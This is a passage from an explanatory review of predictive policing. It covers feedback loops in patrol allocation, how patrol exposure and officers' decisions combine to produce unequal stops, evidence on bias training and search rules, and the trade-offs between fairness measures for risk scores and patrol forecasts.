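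On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest racial gap in five settings when measured by the average share of officers in Black and White neighbourhoods, and in six when measured by comparing each neighbourhood's share of officers with its share of crime.

But its results tended to get worse over time. The table shows how many of the eight settings had each gap widen during the simulation.

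| Gap that widened | PredPol | One-month map | Long-term map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's gaps also widened fastest on most measures, although the one-month map usually widened the racial gap in officers' share fastest. By the last day, the long-term map was detecting the most crime in six of the eight settings. A city that tested these systems for only a few months might therefore choose PredPol and later regret it. The simulation ended too early to show whether PredPol's average advantage would disappear.

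The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes PredPol used to make its predictions. When it used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used all crimes, patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and the neighbourhoods PredPol over-policed most often included Mount Vernon and Canton, both mostly White. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. Some racial gaps narrowed only because patrols were moving from the Black neighbourhoods where they began to White ones, and those gaps could have reopened in the other direction.

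The simulation's assumptions make these results hard to apply to the real Baltimore. Because it treats recorded crime as all crime, a system scores as fair if it matches the records, even if the records overstate crime in Black neighbourhoods. The simulated patrols also never deter anyone, so sending more officers to a place can only increase the crime police record there. The comparison between systems is more reliable than the racial pattern because all three systems worked under the same assumptions. However, if one system's patrols would deter more crime in practice, the comparison leaves out that benefit.

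### What happens in real deployments

Evidence for runaway loops comes almost entirely from simulations. To observe one in a real city, a researcher would need to know where the software sent officers, whether they went, and what they recorded there. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports that few departments would say whether predictions had led to arrests. Those that answered either couldn't recall or said there had been none.

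*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides the best field evidence on how patrols change the records. It studies an unnamed American jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019, the police department there added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose its squares. Officers received the new squares, but the software kept calculating the old ones in the background. Jabri could therefore compare squares that officers were told to patrol with squares of similar risk that they never saw on their maps.

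Serious property and violent crime fell by about three crimes per 1,000 flagged squares. Weaker evidence suggested that recorded traffic incidents rose. These findings imply that feedback can run in either direction. If a patrol deters robberies, the square records fewer of them, its predicted risk falls and the software sends officers elsewhere. If a patrol mainly finds traffic offences, the square records more offences the more often officers visit. This department's software based its forecasts on thefts, robberies, assaults and reports of shots fired, not traffic offences, so any rise in traffic incidents could not affect them.

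Jabri's study is therefore evidence against a runaway loop in that jurisdiction, at least for the crimes its software used. It did find wider racial disparities in arrests, but these can grow without a runaway loop. In Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found more arrests at predicted places, but no increase after adjusting for the amount of crime there. Neither study followed the same forecasts for years, which a direct test of the long-run prediction would require. They also do not cover drug offences, for which the theory predicts the strongest loop.

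### The same loop without software

The urn model applies even when no computer is involved. A sergeant who sends officers wherever they made the most arrests last month follows the same rule. Lum and Isaac note that human analysts often used the same records to assign patrols before the software existed.

In *Bias in algorithms* (2022), the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) simulated a simple rule, with no machine learning, that assigned patrols in proportion to recorded crime. When two districts had equal crime but one started with 80 percent of the police, the rule kept the 80/20 split throughout. When crime differed between the districts and residents reported a tenth of it or less, the rule sent a growing share of patrols to one district.

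Machine learning made the problem worse. Naive Bayes, a simple model, turned the 80/20 split into 100/0 in about 40 weeks. Even when the two districts started with equal crime and patrols, it eventually sent every patrol to one of them. It chose each district in five of ten runs, so it was amplifying random noise. FRA points out that in a real department people would probably step in before one district got every patrol.

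FRA also varied how visible crime was to a passing officer. When nobody reported crime, all the patrols could end up in the district with less crime, because more of that district's crime happened in view. Police who allocated patrols this way would keep returning to a neighbourhood where people sell drugs on the pavement and overlook one where people sell just as many indoors.

In New York, arrest records changed after the police changed their strategy. In the 1990s they moved their enforcement against public marijuana possession from transit stations and tourist areas to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. According to research that Isaac reviews, arrests rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, with the highest proportion in mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The housing police went from no such arrests to 3,769. These figures show police strategy affecting the records, but not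 whether the new arrests determined where officers went next, which would complete the loop. If commanders did use the arrests that way, cancelling a software contract would not have stopped the loop.

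## How patrolling and officers' decisions each produce unequal stops

Whether patrols follow a forecast, last month's arrests or a sergeant's hunch, an officer still has to decide whom to stop. Residents of one neighbourhood can experience more stops because police spend more time there, because officers there stop people more readily, or for both reasons. The two causes multiply:

stops per resident = patrol hours per resident × stops per patrol hour

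The first factor is exposure to police patrols. The second depends largely on officers' decisions, but also on their orders and on how people on the street behave.

### What remains after fixing one factor

Suppose police spend two patrol hours a year per resident where group A lives and one where group B lives. Suppose also that officers make 0.03 stops per patrol hour in group A's area and 0.02 in group B's.

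| | Group A | Group B | A's figure divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol hours per resident | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Stops per patrol hour | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| Stops per resident | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3 |

Group A has six stops a year for every 100 residents and group B has two. Group A's rate is three times as high because it gets twice as many patrol hours per resident and officers decide to make 1.5 times as many stops per patrol hour. If officers made 0.02 stops an hour everywhere, group A would still have four stops per 100 residents, twice group B's rate. If instead both groups had one patrol hour per resident and officers kept their current hourly stop rates, group A would have three stops per 100 residents, 1.5 times group B's rate.

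Percentages are harder to interpret than ratios here. The original gap is four stops per 100 residents. Equalising officers' decisions removes two of those stops, or 50 percent, and equalising patrols removes three, or 75 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because some stops would disappear under either change. The percentage of a disparity that patrolling "explains" therefore depends on how the researcher treats the overlap.

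An exposure gap doesn't by itself prove unfairness. Group A may live in busier places, call the police twice as often or suffer twice as many robberies, and equal patrols would then serve its victims worse. A higher stop rate per hour doesn't prove prejudice either, because officers may see more offences in some places than in others. To judge either factor, a researcher has to find out what else differs between the neighbourhoods.

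### Searches in the West Midlands

Vomfell and Stewart (2021), in *Officer bias, over-patrolling, and ethnic disparities in stop and search*, made a similar calculation for West Midlands Police in England, using 36,028 searches by 1,194 officers between April 2014 and September 2018. Black people made up about 6 percent of the area's population but 18 percent of the people searched. Asian people made up 20 percent of the population and 25 percent of the people searched.

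Vomfell and Stewart compared each officer's searches with two baselines. One was the ethnic mix of suspects in the crimes the officer had responded to. The other was the ethnic mix of residents in the places the officer patrolled, weighted by how often they went there. If 30 percent of an officer's searches were of Black people and the officer's patrol area was 15 percent Black, the officer would score 2 on the patrol baseline.

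| | Black people | Asian people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the force's searches, relative to share of population | 2.79 | 1.26 |
| Share of residents where the median officer patrolled, relative to the whole force area | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| Share of the median officer's searches, relative to residents where the officer patrolled | 1.78 | 1.03 |
| Share of the median officer's searches, relative to the officer's crime suspects | 1.41 | 1.56 |

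The product of the second and third rows is 2.4 for Black people and 1.2 for Asian people, which accounts for most of the first row. The remainder arises because the median officer differs from the force's overall average. Officers' choices contributed more than patrolling to the disparity for Black people, while nearly all of the disparity for Asian people came from patrolling.

The Asian figure of 1.03 combines two groups of officers who cancelled each other out. Roughly half searched Asian people more than expected from the patrol baseline, and roughly half searched them less. Vomfell and Stewart suggest that this split may come from combining people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi background, since police search people of Indian background less often. There was no such split for Black people. For 86 percent of officers, the estimated probability that the officer searched Black people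 more than expected from the patrol baseline was above 95 percent. The comparison with crime suspects was much less certain, and the data on suspects came from police records.

In *Ethnic disparities in stop and search decompose into officer bias and over-patrolling*, a plain-language summary, Vomfell and Stewart conclude that searches would remain disproportionate even if every officer's bias were corrected. They estimate that if officers searched people in proportion to the ethnic makeup of the areas they patrolled, Black people's share of searches would be nearly 1.4 times their share of the population.

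Vomfell and Stewart call the officers' factor "bias" but say it is not equivalent to discrimination. The patrol baseline counts residents, but the people on a high street at night may live elsewhere. Estimates of where officers went also relied on records of the crimes and incidents they attended, so the patrol factor partly reflects where people asked for help. Vomfell and Stewart say their data cannot show why police patrolled minority areas more, or to what extent crime was the reason.

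Officers' contribution to unequal stops also partly reflects the teams they work in. An officer's own ethnicity made no detectable difference to whom they searched, but the ethnic mix of searches varied considerably between teams. Vomfell and Stewart presume this variation arises because teams have different jobs.

### Phone locations in 21 American cities

Few departments keep detailed records of where officers spend their shifts. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses anonymised phone locations from 21 large US cities between February and November 2017. The researchers identified 9,833 officers by finding phones that were in a police station on at least five days a month and that moved from home to the station, around the city, back to the station and home again. They then added up the hours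 these officers spent in each neighbourhood of about 1,000 residents, leaving out any movement faster than 50 miles an hour.

Police spent 3.6 percent more time in neighbourhoods where the Black share of the population was ten percentage points higher. Among neighbourhoods in the same city, the difference was about 5.3 percent. It fell to 3.4 percent after adjusting for population, income, education, nearby homicides and the share of residents who returned their census forms, a rough measure of community ties. These indicators of need explained about 35 percent of the extra police time in Black neighbourhoods and all of it in Asian neighbourhoods.

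The other 65 percent is not necessarily bias. Homicides are well recorded but rare, and residents may need police for problems that don't follow the same pattern as homicides. The researchers reached much the same conclusions when they used more years of homicide data and, for New York, non-emergency calls.

Cities also vary widely around these averages. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police spent over 100 more hours in the neighbourhoods with the highest Black share than in those with the highest white share, but social and economic differences explained almost all of that gap. In Austin, Texas, the gap was smaller, but those differences explained less of it. The model explained 27 percent more variation in police time when race was added. Chen and colleagues infer that changing police policy could reduce disparities more in Austin, while Charlotte's police department could not fix the city's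 inequality alone.

Commanders may not be solely responsible for exposure, since officers' decisions may affect it as well as stops per hour. UCLA Anderson Review, published by Chen's business school, reports that there was generally no racial gap in police presence during the first hour of a shift. More officers went into Black neighbourhoods around the third hour, so the areas assigned to officers may not have caused the gap. Officers may have chosen to go to those neighbourhoods, or dispatchers may have sent them.

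Exposure can also affect officers' decisions. Chen and colleagues point to *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), in which the US Supreme Court allowed officers to count an area's reputation for crime as one reason to suspect someone. If officers treat a square on a prediction map as a high-crime area, the forecast could increase both patrol hours and stops per hour.

In six of the cities, including New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, the researchers could also compare police presence with arrests. After they adjusted for neighbourhood conditions, police presence accounted for 57 percent of the additional arrests in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, and the number of arrests per hour of presence accounted for the other 43 percent. The pattern for stops was very similar.

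This split depends heavily on the adjustment for poverty, homicide and the other neighbourhood conditions. Without it, the same calculation attributes only 38 percent of the arrest gap to police presence, because in these six cities those conditions explained much of the difference in arrests per hour but none of the difference in police time. The 57 percent also describes the gap in 2017, and arrests might not change by the same proportion if a city moved its patrols.

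### Why records of stops can hide bias

Auditors often have records of stops but no measure of people's exposure to police, so they check whether officers treated people of different races differently after stopping them. This check can give the wrong answer if race affected whom officers stopped.

Suppose officers see 100 white people and 100 Black people in similar circumstances. In each group, ten people are fighting and 90 are doing nothing serious. Officers stop everyone who is fighting, and they also stop 40 of the 90 Black people who aren't. They use force on half of the people fighting and a tenth of the others they stop.

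| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| People officers saw | 100 | 100 |
| People officers stopped | 10 | 50 |
| People on whom officers used force | 5 | 9 |
| Force as a share of stops | 50% | 18% |
| Force as a share of people seen | 5% | 9% |

An auditor with only the stop records would find that officers used force in 50 percent of stops of white people and 18 percent of stops of Black people. Officers would appear harsher towards white people, even though Black people were nearly twice as likely to experience force. The stop records would omit the 90 white people whom officers saw but did not stop.

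Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, show that this distortion arises whenever officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop. Adding control variables often cannot remove it. They developed a correction and applied it to New York stop records from 2003 to 2013. The estimated number of handcuffings of Black and Hispanic people due to racial bias was about 10,000 when stops were assumed to be unbiased and about 56,000 after the correction. With the correction, the estimated share of uses of force against these groups that were discriminatory rose from 10 to 39 percent.

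The correction requires an estimate of the share of stops that would not have happened if the person had been white. The records don't contain this information, so the researchers used separate research that estimated the share at 32 percent for Black people and 35 percent for Hispanic people. In a correction published in February 2026, Knox and colleagues reported that a coding error had applied 35 percent to both groups in one set of results. Fixing it changed some numbers slightly but none of the conclusions.

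They also have to assume that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a Black or Hispanic person pass, and that the records capture every other relevant difference between encounters. These assumptions are weaker than those in earlier work, but the researchers acknowledge that some are hard to check. Their method also leaves out the decision to send more officers to some neighbourhoods, so even the figure of 56,000 covers only what happened after an officer had seen someone.

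New York now publishes data on low-level police encounters under its How Many Stops Act. The Thurgood Marshall Institute, a civil rights research body, reports racial disparities in those encounters too in *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*. The data help auditors by including contacts that fell short of a formal stop, but they still leave out people whom officers saw and did not approach.

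### How bias is spread among officers

If a few officers cause most of the inequality that comes from officers' decisions, a department could retrain or dismiss them. Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples*, tested whether a few officers were responsible, using speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol. Speeding tickets suit this test because a driver's speed largely determines how serious the offence is. In Florida, driving ten miles an hour over the limit costs about $75 more than driving nine over, and officers often record nine for faster drivers as a favour.

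Black and Hispanic drivers received this favour less often than white drivers. That could be because Black and Hispanic drivers were driving faster, and a ticket doesn't show the driver's true speed if the officer reduced it. Goncalves and Mello therefore estimated how fast each group drove from the tickets of officers who never reduced anyone's speed, about a third of the force. They concluded that 42 percent of officers discriminated.

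In Goncalves and Mello's 2018 working paper, whose estimates differ slightly from the published ones, the most common level of discrimination among officers was zero. But an officer more discriminatory than 90 percent of colleagues was nearly twice as likely to give a discount to a white driver as to a minority driver.

In the working paper's simulations of several remedies, dismissing the most discriminatory officers narrowed the gap in discounts only modestly. Moving officers between counties, so that minority drivers met more lenient ones, removed almost all of it. This worked because much of the statewide gap came from minority drivers using roads where officers were stricter with everyone. But reassignment would not make any officer less prejudiced, and white drivers in some counties would presumably meet stricter officers than before.

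The Florida study measures how severely officers punished drivers, not whom they stopped, so its 42 percent isn't directly comparable with the 86 percent in the West Midlands. A pattern shared by nearly all officers suggests that common practices or working conditions matter more than a prejudiced minority. But an error in the patrol baseline could also produce the same pattern. If Black people made up a larger share of people on the street than of residents, almost every officer would seem to search them too often.

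### Training

Implicit bias is a mental association between a group and a trait, such as criminality, that affects a person's judgment without their realizing it. Many police departments try to reduce it with training. Glaser (2024), in *Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias*, cites a survey of 155 large American departments in which 69 percent said they had run such training.

In *Implicit Bias Training for Police*, Worden, Najdowski and colleagues (2024) evaluated a one-day course in a randomised trial with 14,471 New York officers. Groups of commands took the course at different times between May 2018 and April 2019, so the researchers could compare trained officers with those still waiting. They found no statistically significant effect on racial or ethnic disparities in stops, frisks, searches, arrests, summonses or use of force. According to the public radio station WCLK (2020), Worden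 called this a "null result", meaning that it neither proves nor disproves that the training changes behaviour.

One reason for the result may be that many officers made little use of the training. In a survey that Glaser describes, 42 percent said they had not tried to apply it at all in the month after the course, and only 27 percent said they had done so frequently. In addition, New York's stop disparities had already narrowed somewhat after a court ruling, which left less room for improvement.

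*Can police training reduce ethnic/racial disparities in stop and search* (Miller, Quinton and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in six English forces. Trained officers knew the search rules better and were less supportive of ethnic stereotyping. Police records showed no clear change in how often trained officers searched people, how strong their grounds were or whom they searched. In hypothetical cases, the researchers found no bias against Black people even among untrained officers, so the training had nothing to correct on that measure.

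*The Impact of Implicit-Bias-Oriented Diversity Training on Police Officers' Beliefs* (Lai and Lisnek, 2023) found a similar gap between belief and action. A one-day course for American officers immediately improved their knowledge of bias and their intentions to counter it. But Glaser notes that a month later, they reported using strategies against bias less than before the course. He finds this unsurprising, since people learn biased associations over a lifetime. In laboratory tests by Lai and other colleagues, nine methods reduced implicit bias at first, but the effects of all but one disappeared within about a day.

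Some results are more encouraging. Washington State University reports that a study it led found modest improvement after bias training and fewer complaints of discrimination against trained officers. Complaints don't measure racial gaps in stops, and many people who feel mistreated never file one. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested a more intensive course in respectful and fair treatment at crime hot spots in several cities. Officers behaved less disrespectfully and made fewer arrests, and crime fell. If arrests fell by the same proportion for every group, the racial gap would stay the same, but residents would still benefit.

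### Rules that narrow discretion

Glaser recommends giving officers fewer decisions in which bias could matter. His evidence comes mainly from hit rates, the share of searches that find drugs, weapons or other contraband. If searches of white people find contraband more often than searches of Black people, officers have probably been searching Black people on weaker suspicion.

In 1999 the US Customs Service cut its list of reasons for searching a traveller from 43 to six, keeping those most closely related to smuggling. Searches fell by 75 percent from the year before the change to the year after, while the hit rate roughly quadrupled, so officers found contraband about as many times as before. The hit rate rose from under 2 percent to 13 percent for Hispanic travellers, and from 6 percent to 16 percent for Black and white travellers.

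This suggests that officers had been searching Hispanic travellers on much weaker grounds, and that tighter rules removed most of the difference. But hit rates can differ even when officers apply the same standard to everyone, if one group contains more people who are obviously carrying something. The change at Customs between 1998 and 2000 is stronger evidence than a comparison at a single time, because the travellers are unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

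The Customs result may not fully apply to street policing. At Customs, every traveller passes an officer, so the decision to search is almost the only one that matters. On the street, officers also decide where to go and whom to watch before they stop anyone, so Glaser expects a smaller effect there.

In California's eight largest police agencies, when officers chose to search someone because the person was on probation or parole, hit rates were higher for white people than for Black or Latino people. The rates were similar when procedure required a search, as during an arrest. This fits Glaser's argument, but people police arrest differ in many ways from people on probation, so the type of search may not be the only reason the results differ.

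In New York, a lawsuit and political pressure led to a much larger change. Police reported more than 685,000 stops in 2011 and about 97 percent fewer by 2015. The fall in stops did not bring the rise in crime that critics had predicted. Police also stopped using vague justifications such as "furtive movements". In 2011, frisks of white people were 1.8 times as likely to find a weapon as frisks of Black people, and by 2015 the ratio was 1.05. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from the narrower grounds for a stop.

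Reported police stops of Black people in New York fell by more than 90 percent between 2011 and 2015. But Black people, who made up about a quarter of the city's population, accounted for about half of the people stopped in 2011 and 59 percent of stops in the first half of 2019. An audit that compared only each group's share of stops would have found no improvement since 2011.

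## What fairness measures and constraints can change

The choice of measure matters as much for forecasts as for stops. Berk, Heidari and colleagues distinguish at least six kinds of fairness for risk scores in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*. Most arguments about policing concern three of them, and a tool usually cannot satisfy all three when groups have different base rates.

### Three standards for a score

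A tool might score people and flag everyone above a cut-off as likely to commit a violent offence within two years. After two years, an auditor can sort the people in each group into true positives (TP), who were flagged and committed such an offence; false positives (FP), who were flagged but did not commit one; false negatives (FN), who were not flagged but committed one; and true negatives (TN), who were not flagged and did not commit one.

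| Standard | What must be the same in each group | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of people the tool flags | (TP + FP) / everyone |
| Equal predictive value | Share of flags that are correct | PPV = TP / (TP + FP) |
| Equal error rates | Share of non-offenders the tool flags, and share of offenders it misses | FPR = FP / (FP + TN) and FNR = FN / (FN + TP) |

Each standard addresses a different complaint. Equal selection rates limit how unevenly police attention is divided between groups. Equal predictive value means an officer can trust a flag equally, whichever group the person belongs to. Equal error rates mean that people who were never going to commit an offence are equally likely to be wrongly flagged in either group.

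Removing race from the inputs does not guarantee any of this, because other data can still act as a proxy for race, as Alikhademi, Drobina and colleagues point out in *A review of predictive policing from the perspective of fairness*.

### Why the standards conflict

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people. In A, 400 people commit the offence (a base rate of 0.4), and in B, 200 do (0.2). In both groups, 60 percent of the people the tool flags are offenders, and the tool misses 40 percent of offenders.

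| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 400 | 200 |
| Offenders the tool flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Non-offenders the tool flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 20% |
| Predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False-negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 160/600 = 27% | 80/800 = 10% |

A non-offender in group A is more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The tool's flags are no less accurate for group A, but it flags more people in that group, so it makes more false flags, and these are spread over fewer non-offenders.

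The same reasoning works for any numbers. Call the base rate p. In a group of N people, pN commit the offence and the tool flags a share (1 − FNR) of them, which gives pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N non-offenders gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

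If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false-negative rate (FNR) but different prevalence (p), their false-positive rates must differ. The exceptions are a tool whose flags are always correct, which has no false positives in either group, and a tool whose flags are never correct.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so a label that was equally reliable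 for both groups had to differ between them in at least one of its error rates.

A department cannot equalise predictive value and both error rates across the two groups, but it can choose which to let differ. To bring group A's false-positive rate down to 10 percent while keeping the predictive value at 60 percent, the tool would have to miss 310 of A's 400 offenders instead of 160. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculates that the same change would mean missing about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended. The department could instead let predictive values differ. If the tool had a false-positive rate of 20 percent and a false-negative rate of 40 percent in both groups, 67 percent of its flags would be correct in A and only 43 percent in B. Chouldechova thinks this may be the better option in some cases, because allowing a small difference in predictive value gives much more freedom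 to balance the error rates.

The effect of the gap in false positives depends on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova shows that if everyone with a high-risk label gets the same extra penalty, the average penalty for non-offenders differs between the two groups by that penalty multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. If deputies visited every flagged person ten times, non-offenders would get an average of 2.7 visits in group A and one in group B. If a flag led to an offer of a job or counselling instead, non-offenders in group A would benefit more.

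### When the unit is a place

Because a map square has no race, an auditor has to decide which people to count as affected when a square is flagged. One option is to count its residents. If 6 percent of a city's Black residents and 2 percent of its white residents live in flagged squares on an average day, Black residents get three times as much directed patrol per person. This measure is the place-based version of a selection rate. Like the patrol baseline in the West Midlands study, it leaves out visitors.

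Another way is to label whole neighbourhoods by race. The Baltimore simulation, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, would count patrols in a neighbourhood with 21 Black, 20 white and 10 Latino residents as policing of a Black neighbourhood. The study's other racial measure divides an area's share of officers by its share of crime, so an area with 6 percent of the officers and 4 percent of the crime has a ratio of 1.5. Equal shares of officers and equal ratios are both reasonable aims, but they conflict when some areas have more crime than others.

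Predictive value is easy to apply to place-based forecasts, where it is the share of flagged squares in which police then record a crime. Error rates are harder to apply, because if officers park in a flagged square all evening and nothing happens, the records look the same whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol prevented a crime.

### When only the records differ

So far, the base rates in the example have reflected how people actually behave. Suppose instead that the two groups behave identically, with 400 offenders in each, but police record every offender in group A and only half of those in group B. The recorded base rates are again 0.4 and 0.2, and an auditor working from the records would see the same table as above.

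The real results for group B depend on how many of its 200 unrecorded offenders the tool flagged. If they are spread evenly among the 800 people without a record, 20 of them are among the 80 apparent false positives, and the tool did not flag the other 180.

| | Group A | Group B, according to the records | Group B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Offenders the tool flagged | 240 | 120 | 140 |
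| Predictive value | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| False-negative rate | 40% | 40% | 65% |
| False-positive rate | 27% | 10% | 10% |

The tool's predictive values and false-negative rates are equal across the two groups when measured against the records, but both are unequal when measured against actual offending. The even scattering is an assumption, but no other assumption would make the tool's error rates equal. Even if all 80 apparent false positives in group B were unrecorded offenders, the tool would still miss half of B's offenders, compared with 40 percent of A's. Under any assumption, non-offenders in A would be at least twice as likely to be flagged as those in B. These unequal errors could not be defended as a reflection of unequal base rates, because the base rates are equal.

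A fair tool could also fail the audit. A tool that flags 400 people in each group and is right about 240 in each would meet all three standards. But police would have records for only 120 of the 240 in group B, so the tool's predictive value there would appear to be 30 percent, half the figure for group A. The auditor would conclude that the tool exaggerated the risk in group B and might recommend flagging fewer people in that group.

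Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out general limits of this kind and applied them to COMPAS. They supposed that white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants were recorded as doing, but that the police had not caught some of them. Even then, the racial gaps grew under most assumptions about who had escaped arrest, and at the usual cut-off the two error rates could not both be equal across the two groups.

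This shows how much an audit relies on an assumption that the auditor can't check with the same data, but it doesn't show that white defendants do reoffend as often. The assumption is safer for some offences than others. Fogliato and colleagues say the limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime, and *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites earlier research that reached a similar conclusion. The evidence of unequal enforcement is strongest for drugs. Surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell them, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

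Better modelling can help a little. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) works out when leaving a factor out of a model trained on rearrests will improve its predictions of reoffending. Neighbourhood might be such a factor, if it predicts rearrest mainly because of where police patrol. But to know whether it is, an analyst needs some idea of how arrests and offences differ.

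### Building a constraint into patrols

The criminologist Andrew Wheeler is more optimistic about algorithms than most people who write about their biases. In *Optimal and Fair Spatial Siting*, he argues that we can adjust algorithms to suit our objectives, provided we define fairness. Researchers have tried this for patrols in two ways.

The first changes the forecast itself. Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, started with a model in which each 300-metre square has a background crime rate, plus a temporary increase after every recent crime. The background rate depends on the square's past crime and on how many white, Black and Hispanic people live there. Normally, an analyst fits such a model by choosing the settings that make the past crimes most probable, which means maximising a quantity called the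 log-likelihood, L. Mohler and colleagues maximised

L − χF

instead. F measures how unequal the patrols would be. For each group, they calculated the average daily share of its residents living in the 50 riskiest squares, then added up the squared differences between every pair of groups. F is zero if all groups get the same patrol per person. The number χ sets how much inequality counts against the model. At zero it is the ordinary forecast, and as χ rises the model gives up more of its fit to past crimes for more equal patrols.

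They fitted the model to Indianapolis crimes from 2012 and tested it on 2013, for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft. Without the penalty, Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents two to four times as much. The penalty made patrols nearly even for robbery and car theft, but for assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still received 20 to 35 percent more than white residents. Some hot spots moved downtown, and others to mainly white areas in the north and south of the city.

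The penalty made the model much less accurate. Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the share of crimes in the flagged squares by those squares' share of the city's area, so random flags would score 1. The ordinary model scored 30 to 250 percent higher than the penalised one, depending on the crime. The penalised model still scored between 6 and a little over 15, while human analysts scored below 3 in an earlier field trial. If that comparison holds for Indianapolis, a department that switched from analysts' maps to the penalised model would gain in both accuracy and fairness. Two of the researchers co-founded PredPol and sat on its board, so they had an interest in showing that such software could be made acceptable, although they reported the loss of accuracy plainly.

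They also warned that the penalty could harm the people it is meant to help. If biased arrests have inflated the records for minority neighbourhoods, some of the lost accuracy was only accuracy at predicting those records, not crime. But if more people there are victims of crime, the penalty moves patrols away from them. The model can't be used to determine which is true. Police learn of most burglaries and robberies from victims, so the risk of moving patrols away from people who need them deserves more weight for those crimes than for drug offences.

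Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, describes a program that limits how a department may use a crime forecast without changing the forecast itself. It picks the set of hot spots with the most predicted crime, subject to a cap on the minority share of the resulting stops. He later published the method in *Justice Quarterly* as *Allocating Police Resources While Limiting Racial Inequality* (2020). The table below extends a small example of his. A department can patrol two of four areas, and each patrolled area will produce 100 stops.

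| Area | Predicted crimes | Share of stops that are of minorities |
|---|---|---|
| W | 30 | 90% |
| X | 29 | 95% |
| Y | 28 | 50% |
| Z | 12 | 40% |

With no cap, the program picks W and X, which have 59 crimes between them, and about 93 percent of the stops are of minorities. A cap of 80 percent rules out that pair, so the program picks W and Y, which have 58 crimes, only one fewer. A cap of 60 percent allows only Y and Z, which have 40 crimes. How much a constraint reduces the total depends on whether another area has nearly as many crimes as the one it excludes.

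Wheeler ranked 500-by-500-metre areas of New York by their violent crime over 12 years. Minorities made up about 70 percent of the city's population and about 90 percent of the people stopped, but more than 95 percent of those stopped in nearly all of the 20 worst hot spots. When Wheeler capped the minority share of people stopped at 80 percent, the hot spots selected had only about 55 percent as much crime. Wheeler concludes that full equality would usually mean choosing areas with much less crime, and that a more realistic aim is for a department to be able to say that its forecasts won't make existing disparities worse.

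He also calls the argument about biased crime data a bit of a red herring. He says the hot spots would still be mostly in minority neighbourhoods if acoustic gunshot sensors replaced crime reports. That seriously weakens the case that better data would end the disparity. But the cap also relies on the racial mix of past stops, which partly reflects whom officers chose to stop. If officers changed whom they stopped, the same patrols could produce a different mix, and the department might not need to give up so much coverage.

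A department could use either method. In *An example of soft constraints in linear programming*, Wheeler notes that his cap is a hard limit while Mohler's penalty is a soft one, and expects them to give similar results. But the methods have different aims. Mohler's penalty equalises patrols, while Wheeler's cap takes into account any difference in stops per patrol hour, but neither method reduces that difference.

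The Baltimore simulation found no correlation between racial fairness and the share of crimes detected. This is compatible with the idea that making a system fairer can lower its accuracy, because the study compared different systems, none of which had a fairness constraint. Systems can differ in fairness while detecting the same share of crime, so a city might be able to switch to a fairer one without losing accuracy. But once the city has the most accurate allocation available, a constraint that rules out that allocation can only keep accuracy the same or lower it.

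Constraints can also fail to remove a disparity because planners apply them to predictions, which contain errors. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) used real income data to test a rule requiring equal average outcomes between groups. About a third of the disparity remained in the true outcomes, although the rule appeared to have removed it. More data did not solve the problem.

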